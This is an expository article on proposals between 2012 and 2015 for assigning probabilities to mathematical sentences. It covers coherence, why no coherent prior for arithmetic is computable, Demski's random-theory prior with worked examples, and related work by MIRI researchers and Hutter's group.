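# Early proposals for computable logical priors, 2012 to 2015

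## What a prior over mathematical sentences is

A logical prior is a function that gives every sentence of a formal mathematical language a probability before anyone takes proofs or observations into account. Many of those sentences have not been proved or refuted. Between 2012 and 2015, researchers around the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, and computer scientist Marcus Hutter's group in Australia proposed several such functions and worked out where each one fails. In 2016 a different kind of algorithm, the logical inductor, largely replaced them.

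The uncertainty here is about facts that already follow from what one accepts. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a computer whose program an onlooker knows but whose output the onlooker cannot predict. If the output depends on a coin toss that the onlooker did not see, only looking at the coin will help. If the program instead works out whether the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is odd or even, there is nothing to observe, and the onlooker can find the answer by thinking for longer.

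People also assign probabilities in the second case. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) observes that most people would give each of the ten possible values of the 10^100th digit of π a probability of about 1/10, although the digit is fixed and nothing about it is random. A mathematician who has not yet tried dividing a huge number N would put the probability that it is prime at about 1 in ln N, which is about 1 in 230 for a number near 10^100. Mathematicians also had firm opinions about Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, although it was open throughout the years when these priors appeared. A logical prior is an attempt to specify what such probabilities should be initially.

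### Sentences, proofs and theories

The priors are defined over sentences of first-order logic. Its vocabulary consists of variables, symbols for functions and relations, an equals sign, the connectives "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers "for all" and "there is". A sentence is a formula in which a quantifier binds every variable. The formula "y is greater than x" is not a sentence, since it has no truth value until someone chooses x and y. Adding quantifiers turns it into the sentence "for all x there is a y greater than x".

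A proof is a finite list of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. A computer can check any proof and can also list all proofs, so it will eventually find a proof of every provable sentence. If a sentence has no proof, the search goes on forever, and no general procedure can determine whether a given search will succeed. Most of the difficulties with logical priors result from this asymmetry.

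A theory is a set of sentences. It is consistent if no contradiction follows from it, and complete if, for every sentence of the language, it contains either that sentence or its negation. The standard example is Peano arithmetic (PA), a list of axioms for the whole numbers with addition, multiplication and induction. Kurt Gödel showed that PA, if consistent, leaves some sentences undecided, including the one that expresses PA's own consistency. Everything below assumes that PA is consistent. There are infinitely many ways to extend PA to a complete consistent theory, each settling all the undecided sentences in a compatible way.

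### Coherence

Fix a background theory, which may be PA or may be pure logic with no axioms at all, and let "provable" mean provable from it. A function P from sentences to numbers between 0 and 1 is coherent if it meets three conditions, here in the form that Yuan gives them:

- every provable sentence has probability 1;
- provably equivalent sentences have equal probability;
- P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B) for all sentences A and B.

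It follows that P(A) and P(not A) add up to 1, that a refutable sentence has probability 0, and that if A implies B, then P(A) is at most P(B).

For example, a language might have only two basic sentences, A and B, and the single axiom "A or B". The axiom leaves three possible cases: both true, only A true, and only B true. Suppose these have weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the probability of a sentence is the total weight of the cases in which it holds. Then P(A and B) = 1/2 and P(A and not B) = 1/4, which add up to P(A) = 3/4. Someone who gave A probability 0.9 but gave "A and B" and "A and not B" only 0.3 each would be incoherent, because those two probabilities add up to 0.6.

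Every coherent function corresponds to a probability distribution over the complete consistent theories that extend the background theory, and every such distribution gives a coherent function. The second direction is easy to prove. If P(A) is the probability that a theory drawn from the distribution contains A, then P is coherent because every such theory contains all the provable sentences, and each one that contains A also contains exactly one of "A and B" and "A and not B".

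Conversely, any coherent P gives a way to choose a complete, consistent theory at random so that each sentence A is included with probability P(A). List all sentences as A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on. The theory includes A₁ with probability P(A₁) and otherwise includes its negation. Each later sentence is decided the same way, using its conditional probability given the choices already made. The theory is complete because it contains every sentence or its negation. It is consistent because a proof of a contradiction would use only finitely many of the chosen sentences, and a refutable combination has probability 0 and is never chosen. The probability of including A₂ is P(A₁ and A₂) + P(not A₁ and A₂), which equals P(A₂), and the same sum works for later sentences. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, use measure theory to prove the equivalence for arithmetic.

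The idea of giving probabilities directly to sentences is much older than MIRI. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, trace it to the Polish logician Jerzy Łoś, who wrote on it in 1955, and credit Haim Gaifman's 1964 work with the notion of coherence. The philosopher Hilary Putnam wanted a language rich enough for science, but he also wanted a machine to be able to compute the probabilities, which is in tension with coherence.

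Coherence has the awkward consequence that a reasoner must be certain of everything the background theory proves, which philosophers call logical omniscience. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then PA can prove it by a written-out calculation, and a function coherent with respect to PA must give the sentence probability 1, the same as 1 + 1 = 2. Only sentences that the theory leaves undecided can have probabilities between 0 and 1. A coherent function therefore describes where a reasoner might end up after unlimited thought, and it cannot assign 1/10 to a claim about a distant digit. The early proposals accepted logical omniscience for the final probabilities and represented the reasoner's ignorance in the successive approximations to them.

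### Computable, approximable, and out of reach

How near a program can come to a given prior is a matter of degree, and three grades matter for everything that follows.

A probability is computable if a program can take any whole number n and return a fraction within 2⁻ⁿ of the true value. Lopez-Wild illustrates this with π in *Computable Bayesian Epistemology*. Once a program has printed 3.1415, we know that π lies between 3.1415 and 3.1416, and each further digit narrows the gap tenfold. A prior is computable if a single program can approximate the probability of every sentence in this way.

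A probability is approximable if a program can produce an endless series of guesses that converge to it, with no guarantee of how close any particular guess is. Mercier and colleagues give an example that needs only PA. Their procedure goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one unless PA together with the sentences already accepted refutes it, in which case it accepts the negation. The accepted sentences form a complete consistent theory, and the function that gives them 1 and all others 0 is coherent. No program can carry out this procedure exactly, because it requires knowing that no refutation exists. But a program can approximate it at stage t by using only refutations of length up to t, then repeat the process with a larger t. The verdict on the first sentence changes at most once, when a refutation turns up. After that, the verdict on the next sentence changes at most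 once more, and so on, so every verdict eventually settles. However, nobody can tell whether a slightly longer proof will overturn a verdict that has stood for a billion stages.

A prior made only of zeros and ones is useless for learning, because new information cannot change it. Averaging several completions fixes this. For example, one completion can extend PA plus the sentence "PA is consistent", and another can extend PA plus the negation of that sentence, with each given weight 1/2. (The negation is false, but PA does not refute it, by Gödel's theorem.) The average is still coherent and approximable. It assigns probability 1/2 to the consistency of PA, and someone who then accepts that PA is consistent discards the second completion and raises the probability to 1.

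Mercier and colleagues think approximability is worth very little, since the user doesn't learn anything definite about the value at any finite time. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2016) objects more specifically that a program could print arbitrary numbers for a claim about a long computation until the computation finishes, then jump to 0 or 1, and still count as approximating a coherent prior. So approximability is a minimum requirement, and it doesn't ensure that the guesses along the way are any good.

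Some priors do not reach even that minimum. The usual reason is the Gaifman condition, which requires the probability of "for all x, A(x)" to equal the limit of the probabilities of "A(0) and A(1) and … and A(n)" as n grows. Suppose a function is coherent with respect to PA and meets this condition. It must give Goldbach's conjecture probability 1 if the conjecture is true, because PA proves each single case by calculation, so every finite conjunction has probability 1 and so does the limit. If the conjecture is false, PA refutes it and the probability is 0. Mercier and colleagues repeat the step for each further layer of quantifiers and conclude that the function gives 1 to every true sentence of arithmetic and 0 to every false one. Every approximable function can be defined by a formula of arithmetic, but Alfred Tarski proved that no such formula can define arithmetical truth, so this function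 is not approximable. According to *Logical Induction*, the prior that Hutter and colleagues published in 2013 has no computable approximation either.

### Why a coherent prior for arithmetic cannot be computable

No computable, coherent function assigns probability 1 to every axiom of PA. The proof uses complete theories. The result does not follow directly from the fact that no program can decide which sentences are provable. A coherent function can assign probability 1 to sentences that have no proof, so its values need not show which sentences are provable.

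Suppose a program computes such a function P. A procedure can then go through a list of all sentences, accepting either each sentence or its negation. Let C be the conjunction of everything accepted so far, starting with a trivial truth. For the next sentence A, the procedure computes the conditional probability, P(A and C) divided by P(C), with an error of at most 1/12. If the result is above 5/12, the true value is above 1/3, and the procedure accepts A. Otherwise, the true value is at most 1/2, so the conditional probability of "not A" is at least 1/2, and the procedure accepts "not A". Either way, the accepted sentence has conditional probability above 1/3.

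The threshold is 1/3 rather than 1/2 because comparing a computable number with exactly 1/2 can take forever. If the number is 1/2, no finite approximation will show which side it falls on. The two conditional probabilities add up to 1, so at least one of them is at least 1/2, and a finite approximation is enough to show that it exceeds 1/3.

After n steps P(C) is still above 3⁻ⁿ, so dividing by it is safe. Since refutable sentences have probability 0, the bound also means that PA does not refute C, so the accepted sentences are consistent with PA and with one another. The procedure accepts or rejects every sentence, and it accepts every theorem of PA because a theorem's conditional probability is 1. The accepted sentences therefore form a complete consistent extension of PA, and a program can decide whether any given sentence belongs to it by running the procedure until it reaches that sentence.

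No such extension exists. Call the deciding program D. Gödel's method of self-reference yields a sentence G for which PA proves "G holds exactly if D rejects G". If D accepts G, PA can reproduce that finite run and so proves "not G", which means the extension contains both G and its negation. If D rejects G, PA proves that too, and so proves G, which means the extension contains a sentence that D rejected. Both cases are impossible, so the program for P cannot exist.

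Mercier and colleagues prove the theorem with a slightly different test. They check in parallel whether "A and C" and "not A and C" have probability above 0, and follow whichever check succeeds first. They also rule out priors that a program can approximate only from one side, with guesses that never overshoot. A lower bound on P(not A) gives an upper bound on P(A), so one-sided bounds for all sentences would converge on every value from both sides and make P computable.

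The argument works even if P is not certain of PA. Robinson arithmetic, a small theory with finitely many axioms, proves the result of every computation that halts. If P assigns the conjunction of those axioms any probability above 0, the procedure can start with C equal to that conjunction and reach the same contradiction. Computable coherent functions do exist if one gives up arithmetic. One example assigns probability 1 to every sentence that is true in a universe with a single object, where 0 = 1, and probability 0 to every other sentence.

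### Π1 and Π2 sentences

Logicians sort the sentences of arithmetic by their quantifiers, and two classes come up constantly in this literature.

A Π1 sentence has the form "for all n, R(n)", where a computation can check each case. One example is Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. The case of 100 can be checked by finding 3 + 97. PA refutes every false Π1 sentence, because a single failing case is enough to refute it. But a true Π1 sentence may have no proof in PA. For example, the consistency of PA is a Π1 sentence ("for all n, n does not encode a proof of a contradiction"), and PA does not prove it.

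A Π2 sentence has the form "for all m there is an n with R(m, n)", where a computation can again check each R(m, n). The standard example is the twin prime conjecture. It is the claim that for every m there is a prime p greater than m such that p + 2 is also prime. For m = 1000, a search finds 1019 and 1021. If there were no such pair for some m, the search would run for ever without establishing that none exists. So calculation alone can neither establish a Π2 sentence nor, in general, refute a false one.

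Ideally, a prior would treat a Π1 sentence roughly as a scientist treats a general law. MIRI's *New report* (2014) states the hope that a rational agent's confidence in a true Π1 sentence should rise towards 1 as the agent sees more cases of it. Coherence alone does not guarantee this. In the half-and-half prior described earlier, every case of "n does not encode a proof of a contradiction" has probability 1, because PA proves each one, but the general sentence stays at 1/2.

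### Solomonoff's universal prior

The model for several of the proposals was a prior over strings of bits that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. It is defined using a universal computer, one that can run any program, with an endless series of coin flips as its input. The prior probability M(x) of a string x is the chance that the output begins with x. A program of k bits turns up with probability 2⁻ᵏ, so strings with short programs get most of the weight. If a 100-bit program prints a million ones, that string has probability at least 2⁻¹⁰⁰, compared with 2 to the power of minus one million under plain coin flipping. For every computable probability distribution, there is a positive constant such that M(x) is always at least that constant times the probability of x under the distribution. Someone who starts from M therefore needs only a fixed amount of extra evidence to catch up with someone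 who started from the right distribution. M is not computable, but a program can approach it from below by running more and more inputs for longer and longer. Strictly, M is a semimeasure, with total probability below 1, because some programs stop printing. M does not carry over directly to mathematics. One can number the sentences and let the nth bit record whether the nth sentence is true, but Demski pointed out in *Logical Prior Probability* (2012) that M does not reflect what the bits stand for, and after someone accepts a sentence A, some probability remains on the negations of A's consequences.

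### Four requirements from December 2013

According to *Results from MIRI's December workshop*, MIRI's workshop on logic, probability and reflection, held from 14 to 20 December 2013, led to seven quick write-ups. In one of them, *Scientific Induction in Probabilistic Mathematics*, Hahn (2013) described what the participants wanted from a prior. He imagined a mathematician with finite memory who keeps only a set S of sentences in mind. Coherence then applies only within S, so equivalent sentences must have equal probability if their equivalence can be proved using only sentences from S. The prior must also meet four requirements beyond coherence.

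1. **Computability.** A program should be able to work out the prior from S, and it should be able to approximate quickly what happens when the mathematician adopts a new axiom.
2. **A stable limit.** As S grows to take in the whole language, the probabilities should converge to a coherent limit, and the limit should not depend on the order in which sentences joined S.
3. **A floor.** A sentence of length ℓ should have probability at least 2 to the power of −ℓ, unless coherence forces it to 0.
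4. **Respect for known frequencies.** Given that 90 per cent of the sentences φ(0), φ(1), …, φ(N) are true, the probability of any particular φ(c) should be about 0.9, unless logic dictates otherwise.

The first requirement can be met only because it is restricted to S. Over the whole language, the floor gives the axioms of Robinson arithmetic a positive probability, which no computable coherent function can do, by the argument above. A program may therefore compute the probabilities for each finite S, but the limit in the second requirement is at best approximable.

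The floor matters because, in Bayesian reasoning, a hypothesis that starts at probability 0 stays there whatever the evidence. A 40-bit sentence is guaranteed a probability of only about one in a trillion, but later evidence can raise it. Several of the constructions also use 2 to the power of minus the length as a sentence's weight, which is the chance that a random process for picking sentences will draw that sentence.

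The workshop participants spent most of their discussion on the frequency requirement, which Hahn called subtle and hard to formalize. Demski's prior came closest to what they wanted among the priors under consideration, but it does not meet this requirement.

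## Demski's prior of 2012, built from randomly drawn sentences

Abram Demski, then a researcher at the Institute for Creative Technologies in California, presented the earliest of these priors at a 2012 conference on artificial general intelligence. His random-theory prior builds a theory by drawing sentences at random and throwing out any that contradict the ones already kept. The probability of a sentence is the chance that it ends up in the theory.

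Demski (2009) had already asked, in *prior over assertions*, a post to a small mailing list, what a simplicity prior would look like for someone who accepts Solomonoff's approach but wants to state beliefs as logical axioms instead of programs. Solomonoff's prior did not transfer to this setting as easily as Demski first expected.

### The trouble with numbering the sentences

The simplest way to adapt M, Solomonoff's prior over strings of bits, is to apply it to a numbered list of sentences, with one bit for the truth value of each. M ignores logical consequence, and Demski further objected that M is a mixture of programs that print their bits from left to right, whereas a program that derives consequences from axioms finds them in whatever order the proofs come up. Sentence 5,000 might have a three-line proof, while sentence 12 has a proof of a million lines, or none. A program that must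 print bit 12 before bit 13 may therefore wait forever. Guessing doesn't help, because the self-reference argument that rules out a computable coherent prior for arithmetic also rules out any program that prints a 1 for every theorem of PA and a 0 for every refutable sentence.

In *Using the universal prior for logical uncertainty (retracted)*, the pseudonymous LessWrong contributor cousin_it (2018) tried to make the numbered list work. M is a distribution over whole sequences, so one can update it on the seventh bit without specifying the first six. cousin_it proposed searching through all PA proofs in order of length and updating M on the corresponding bit whenever the search proved or refuted a sentence. Each update would shift M's probabilities for all the other bits. cousin_it predicted that these probabilities would come to reflect every computable regularity among the theorems, far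 ahead of the proof search. One such regularity is that B is provable whenever A and "A implies B" are.

In the comments, Vanessa Kosoy asked which theorem supported this. The closest one she knew of was in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, where Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011) studied sequences that follow a rule only in places. In their main example, every even bit copies the odd bit before it, and the odd bits are arbitrary. They proved that if M is normalised, so that the probabilities of 0 and 1 for the next bit add up to 1, the probability it gives to the copied bits approaches 1. The same holds for any rule that can be applied by a program that always halts and is right whenever it makes a prediction. Without normalisation, M fails on some of the sequences with copied bits.

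However, that theorem applies to a predictor that has seen every earlier bit, while a proof search reveals bits out of order and never reveals those for undecided sentences. Kosoy added that, as far as she knew, nobody had proved that M gives two future bits equal probabilities when a computable rule makes them equal.

The author later retracted the claim. It relied on the idea that a hypothesis with a positive prior must rise to probability 1 if all the data fit it, and the author gave a small counterexample. Suppose a prior is an equal mixture of two hypotheses, E and O. Under E, all even bits are 0 and the odd bits are coin flips. Under O, all odd bits are 0 and the even bits are coin flips. If every bit is 0, each odd bit favours O by a factor of two and each even bit favours E by the same factor. The probability of E therefore alternates between 1/3 and 1/2 forever, although E fits all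 the data.

The counterexample uses a mixture of two hypotheses, and M contains far more. cousin_it would have been surprised to see M behave this way with computable hypotheses but could not prove that it doesn't. Scott Garrabrant, a MIRI researcher, replied that any such success would depend on which hypotheses M contains. Suppose that every even bit is 1 and that no program can compute the odd bits. If a hypothesis that predicts all the odd bits correctly is added to the mixture, it gains a factor of two on each of them over hypotheses that treat them as coin flips. It can then give an even bit a 90 per cent chance of being 0, lose a factor of ten, and make up the loss within four odd bits. It can repeat this for ever, so the mixture never learns the rule for the even bits.

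Another commenter, Wei Dai, raised a problem that would remain even if someone proved the missing theorem. A short program could search all PA proofs up to length 10^100, print the results, and toss a coin for each sentence left unsettled. It would match every bit that a feasible proof search could supply, and few other programs of similar length would do as well. After enough updates, M would consist almost entirely of programs like this one, so its predictions would come from brute-force proof searches too large for anyone to run.

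### Drawing a theory at random

Demski instead builds the logic into the random process, which generates sentences from a simple grammar. It picks the outermost part of a sentence first ("and", "not", "for all", an equation and so on), each with a fixed probability, and then fills in the parts in the same way. Variables, predicates and functions carry numbers, which the process writes digit by digit, with a chance of 1/11 for each of the ten digits and 1/11 for stopping. Using a symbol numbered 7 therefore multiplies the sentence's chance of being drawn by 1/121, and using one numbered 42 multiplies it by 1/1,331. This chance shrinks roughly exponentially with the sentence's length, but it is never zero.

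The process then runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty theory, or with some chosen axioms.
2. Draw a sentence from the grammar, independently of all earlier draws.
3. If the sentence contradicts the theory so far, discard it. Otherwise add it.
4. Go back to step 2, and never stop.

P(A) is the probability that A enters the theory at some point. Early draws constrain later ones. If the process draws "there are exactly two objects" first, it will discard "there are at least three objects" whenever it comes up.

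The process never ends, but it settles any given sentence after finitely many draws. A consistent theory cannot refute both A and "not A", so at every stage at least one of them is still admissible. Let m be the smaller of their two weights. Each draw has a chance of at least m of adding one of them, so the chance that neither has entered after k draws is at most (1 − m)ᵏ, which shrinks to zero as k grows. Once one of them is in, the process discards the other. The result is therefore a complete consistent theory with probability 1.

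### Why the prior is coherent

The prior is coherent because any probability distribution over complete consistent theories gives a coherent function. Demski also proves coherence, stated as four rules, directly from the process of drawing random sentences.

A refutable sentence has probability 0, because it contradicts every theory and the process always discards it. A provable sentence has probability 1, because it contradicts no consistent theory and the process accepts it the first time the grammar produces it. The chance that a sentence of weight w has not been drawn after k draws is (1 − w)ᵏ, which approaches 0 as k grows.

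If A implies B, then P(A) is at most P(B). Once the theory contains A, the process discards any sentence that would exclude B, because that sentence also contradicts A. B can therefore still be added, and the process eventually draws it. So with probability 1, a theory contains all the logical consequences of its members.

The remaining rule is P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B). A theory that contains A or contains B also contains "A or B", by the rule about implication. Conversely, a theory that contains "A or B" cannot take in both "not A" and "not B", and since it settles both questions, it ends up with at least one of A and B. So P(A or B) is the chance of getting at least one of them. By the same reasoning P(A and B) is the chance of getting both. Adding P(A) to P(B) counts the theories with both sentences twice, which is exactly what the right-hand side does. (The last line of the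 published proof has "or" where it needs "and", but the argument is sound.)

These rules yield the three conditions for coherence. Equivalent sentences imply each other, so their probabilities are equal. The addition condition follows from applying the last rule to "A and B" and "A and not B". Their disjunction is equivalent to A and their conjunction is refutable, so P(A) = P(A and B) + P(A and not B).

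If A is consistent with the starting theory, the process also guarantees that P(A) is at least the weight of A, because the first draw produces A with a chance equal to its weight and the process then keeps it. In the version that Hahn describes, where weights are proportional to 2^(-length), this minimum meets the floor requirement of the December 2013 workshop. The minimum is also the reason for the prior's trouble with general laws.

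### A pool of six sentences

A small example shows how the choice of pool affects the probabilities. Suppose the language has two basic sentences, a and b, and the pool contains six sentences. The sentences a, "not a", b and "not b" each have weight 1/5, and "a and b" and its negation each have weight 1/10. The table lists the possible first draws and what follows from each.

| First draw | Chance | Chance that "a and b" then holds | Chance that a then holds |
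|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.2 | 1/2 | 1 |
| not a | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |
| b | 0.2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| not b | 0.2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| a and b | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| not (a and b) | 0.1 | 0 | 3/8 |

If a comes first, only b is still undecided. Drawing b or "a and b" makes b true, and drawing "not b" or "not (a and b)" makes it false. Each pair has a combined weight of 0.3, so the probability of b in this case is 1/2.

The bottom row takes one more step. After "not (a and b)", the next draw that matters is equally likely to be a, "not a", b or "not b". Drawing a makes a true, and drawing "not a" makes it false. Drawing b also makes a false, because a and b can't both be true. Drawing "not b" leaves a undecided, with probability 1/2. The probability of a is therefore the average of 1, 0, 0 and 1/2, which is 3/8.

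Multiplying each entry by the chance of its row and summing gives P(a and b) = 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.3 and P(a) = 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.0375 = 0.5375. If a and b were independent fair coin flips, the values would be 0.25 and 0.5.

The difference arises because "a and b" is itself in the pool. When the process draws that sentence or its negation first, the two are equally likely, whereas fair coins would make the conjunction true only a quarter of the time. Drawing the conjunction makes both a and b true, which pushes the probability of each above one half. It also makes them correlated. The probability of b given a is 0.3/0.5375, or about 0.558, so someone who learns a should become slightly more confident of b, although the two are unrelated. If the pool held "a and not b" and its negation instead, P(b) would be 0.4625. The full grammar allows all these combinations, but its probabilities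 still depend on which sentences happen to be short.

### A program that approximates the prior

No program can carry out the process exactly, because step 3 requires checking whether a set of sentences is consistent. *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty: A Modification to the Demski Prior*, a later forum post, notes that a similar step in a variant of the prior needs a halting oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether any program will ever stop.

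Demski's substitute is a Monte Carlo program, which estimates a probability by running a random process many times and counting the outcomes. To estimate P(A), it keeps a search time t and two counters, y for "yes" and n for "no". All three start at 1. Each round goes like this:

1. Empty the prefix, which is the list of sentences kept so far in this round.
2. Draw a sentence from the grammar and add it to the prefix.
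3. Search for a contradiction in the prefix for time t. If the search finds one, backtrack by removing the sentence just added.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the prefix contains A or "not A".
5. Add 1 to y if the prefix contains A, or to n if it contains "not A". Then increase t by 1 and begin a new round.

The estimate of P(A) is y/(n + y). The printed code has two mistakes. It tests the last sentence drawn instead of the last one kept, and it never clears that sentence between rounds, so, as written, every round after the first would stop immediately with the same result. The comments in the code make the intended behavior clear.

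In early rounds t is small, so the program keeps some contradictory theories. Demski quotes an example from Gaifman about the seventeenth-century mathematician Marin Mersenne, who believed that 2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime. This belief, together with his other beliefs about multiplication, implied that 0 = 1, but nobody found the number's factors until 1903. Similarly, a prefix could contain both the axioms of arithmetic and "2⁶⁷ − 1 is prime" until t was large enough for the search to find a factorisation.

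Such errors become rarer as t grows. Suppose the tolerance is 1 per cent. For some number K, the exact process settles A within K draws with probability at least 99.5 per cent. Some finite list of sentences contains all K draws, also with probability at least 99.5 per cent. Apart from these exceptions, only finitely many runs are possible. Every contradiction in them has a finite proof, so once t is large enough, the search finds them all in time. The program then reaches the same verdict as the exact process, given the same draws, with probability at least 99 per cent. The same argument works for any smaller tolerance, so the probability that a round ends in A tends to P(A), and so does the long-run share of such rounds. The starting values of the counters and the faulty early rounds have less and less effect on the average.

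This argument assumes that every round ends, but the program does not quite guarantee this. A prefix may contain a contradiction that the search cannot find in time t, while adding either A or "not A" lets it find one. The program removes only the latest sentence, so it could keep rejecting both forever. The approximation in *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty* avoids this by making a fixed number of draws for each value of t.

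The convergence argument shows that a good enough t exists, but not how to find it. In his 2009 post, Demski had already explained how this differs from Solomonoff's prior, which a program can approach from below by only adding weight. With axioms, the program sometimes has to remove weight, because a theory that has produced results may later turn out to be contradictory. He compared first-order logic to a machine with no "halt" command but with a "self-destruct" command that withdraws everything it has printed. Each theory can self-destruct only once, so for any number of short theories there is a time by which all of them have reached their final state, but nobody can tell when that time has come.

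No program can approximate the prior with a computable error bound that shrinks to zero. With such a program, one could wait until the bound fell below any desired value, so the prior would be computable. But the axioms of Robinson arithmetic can be written as one consistent sentence, and the random-theory prior gives that sentence at least its weight, which is positive. No computable coherent function gives it a probability above zero, so the prior is not computable. With PA as the starting theory, the theorem of Mercier and colleagues about one-sided approximations also implies that no program can approach all the probabilities from below, or all of them from above.

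The method is also slow, especially for updating. The probability of A given B is P(A and B)/P(B), and the direct way to estimate it is to keep only the rounds in which B enters the theory. If P(B) is near the guaranteed minimum for a 40-bit sentence, only about one round in a trillion is kept. Hahn thought the prior would be difficult to compute quickly and saw no clear way to approximate updates quickly either.

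Demski nevertheless saw a use for the unfinished estimates. If a sentence has a proof too long to find in time t, the program treats it like an unprovable one and judges it by how well it fits the evidence, using the connections that the search can find. A general statement whose proof is out of reach should then tend to gain probability as its instances turn out true. Demski said he could not make this precise without further assumptions about the approximation. The convergence theorem does not support this expectation, because it allows any values before the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues raised the same objection to approximability in general.

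### How it compares with priors over programs

In 2009, Demski asked whether a prior over axioms would be equivalent to Solomonoff's. A member of the mailing list guessed that it would, since one can translate logic programs into ordinary ones. Demski asked in reply how one would translate a contradiction. His 2012 paper suggests an answer, using a family of priors over programs that he calls M′.

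The programs in M′ do not have to print their bits in order. They print pairs, each consisting of a location and a bit, so the pair (40, 1) sets the fortieth bit to 1. A program might later print (40, 0), and Demski considers three ways of handling such a conflict:

- In M′₁ the earliest pair for each location counts.
- In M′₂ a program that contradicts itself drops out of the mixture altogether.
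- In M′₃ the latest pair counts, and a program that keeps changing a bit for ever contributes nothing at that location.

Demski compares priors by multiplicative dominance. One prior dominates another if there is a positive constant such that, for every x, the first prior's value is at least that constant times the second's. M dominates every computable distribution in this sense.

In this sense, each prior in the series M, M′₁, M′₂, M′₃ dominates the one before it. An M program, which prints its bits in order, can print them as pairs instead. An M′₁ program can run inside a checker that suppresses any second pair for a location, so it never contradicts itself and survives in M′₂. An M′₃ program can imitate dropping out by printing conflicting pairs for every location forever. Demski conjectured that each step is a real gain, but M′₃ is of little use because no program can approximate it.

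To make the random-theory prior comparable, Demski writes bit strings in logic. One constant stands for the sequence, and two function symbols stand for putting a 0 or a 1 in front of a sequence. "The sequence begins 0011" then becomes an equation, and the probability of that equation under the prior serves as the probability of the string.

Demski conjectured that the resulting prior over strings is exponentially equivalent to M′₂, meaning that each exponentially dominates the other. Exponential dominance is looser than multiplicative dominance. It requires only that one prior's value for x be at least a constant times some fixed power of the other's. If the power is 3, a string with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰ under one prior might have a probability of only about 2⁻³⁰⁰ under the other. The amount of evidence needed can then grow by a constant factor, whereas multiplicative dominance would add only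 a constant amount.

He sketched an argument for each direction. A program can read its random input as a series of sentences, derive their consequences, and print a pair for each bit that follows. If the sentences contradict one another, everything follows from them, so the program eventually prints conflicting pairs and is excluded. M′₂ includes this program and therefore dominates the logical prior. In the other direction, first-order logic can describe any computation, so each program in M′₂ has a counterpart among the theories. But the description may be several times as long as the program, and multiplying the length raises the weight to a power, so he expected only exponential dominance. He called the sketch too informal to be a proof. If the conjecture is right, the answer to his 2009 question is that axioms correspond to programs that can be excluded for printing conflicting pairs.

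### General laws stay below certainty

Demski acknowledges in the conclusion of the 2012 paper that, under this prior, the probability of a general law fails to approach 1, however many instances of it someone observes.

The failure is easiest to see in arithmetic. If the process starts from the axioms of PA, all instances of the Π1 sentence "PA is consistent" have probability 1 from the beginning, as in the half-and-half prior, so observing them changes nothing. The sentence's negation is consistent with PA, so the negation's probability is at least its weight, and the probability of "PA is consistent" must stay below 1 by at least that amount. The same holds for every true Π1 sentence that PA does not prove.

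For a law about a new property A, which the axioms leave open, observations do change the probabilities, and the argument needs one more idea. The sentence "something is not A" has a positive weight, but on its own it does not predict the instances A(0), A(1), A(2) and so on. Theories that contain it could drop out one after another as the instances come in, until the law had all the remaining probability. What blocks this is a single sentence that implies every instance and still denies the law. It uses a fresh predicate N, which appears nowhere else, and has four parts:

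- N holds of 0.
- For all x, if N holds of x, then N holds of x + 1.
- For all x, if N holds of x, then A holds of x.
- There is an x of which A does not hold.

The whole conjunction, K, implies A(n) for every number n that one can write down. For example, it implies A(3) because N holds of 0, and hence of 1, 2 and 3, and A holds wherever N does. But the last part of K contradicts "for all x, A(x)".

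K is consistent unless the axioms, together with finitely many instances, already prove the law. If there are no axioms, the ordinary numbers plus one extra object form a model of K, with N and A true of all the ordinary numbers and false of the extra object, which is its own successor. If the starting theory is PA, the extra objects must obey the laws of addition and multiplication, and PA has models that contain such objects. The induction axioms must cover only formulas in the original vocabulary of arithmetic. If they also covered formulas containing N, the first two parts of K would make N true of everything, and K would contradict itself.

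Let w be the weight of K, so that P(K) is at least w, and let E be the evidence "A(0) and A(1) and … and A(n)". Since K implies E, the probability of K given E is P(K)/P(E), which is at least P(K) and so at least w. K and the law cannot both be true. Therefore

P(for all x, A(x) | E) ≤ 1 − w

for every n. The margin w depends on the length of K and not on the number of instances, so a billion further observations leave the bound exactly where it was.

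The prior learns something from the instances. Suppose the law starts at 0.2, and the theories in which A holds of every number one can write down but fails somewhere else have a total probability of 0.01. The accumulating instances eventually rule out every theory with a counterexample among the numbers one can write down, so the probability of the law rises towards a limit of 0.2/0.21, or about 0.952. The guaranteed margin w may be tiny, perhaps 2⁻²⁰⁰ for a sentence of 200 bits, which is too small to affect any practical bet. The actual shortfall can be larger, because every other sentence that works like K adds to it.

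Demski observed that this behaviour fits the semantics of first-order logic but seems undesirable in other cases. No set of first-order axioms can express that every number is reachable from 0 in finitely many steps, so there may always be further objects that break the law. Someone reasoning about the whole numbers wants to exclude such objects. The prior in *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* (Hutter and colleagues, 2012) excludes them and lets general laws approach certainty, but no program can approximate it.

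## The prior of Hutter and colleagues, which learns general laws

Marcus Hutter and John Lloyd of the Australian National University, with Kee Siong Ng and William Uther, developed a prior that assigns zero probability to cases in which every instance of a general law holds but the law itself is false. They presented the work at a New York workshop in 2011, posted *Probabilities on Sentences in an Expressive Logic* in September 2012, and published it in the *Journal of Applied Logic* in 2013.

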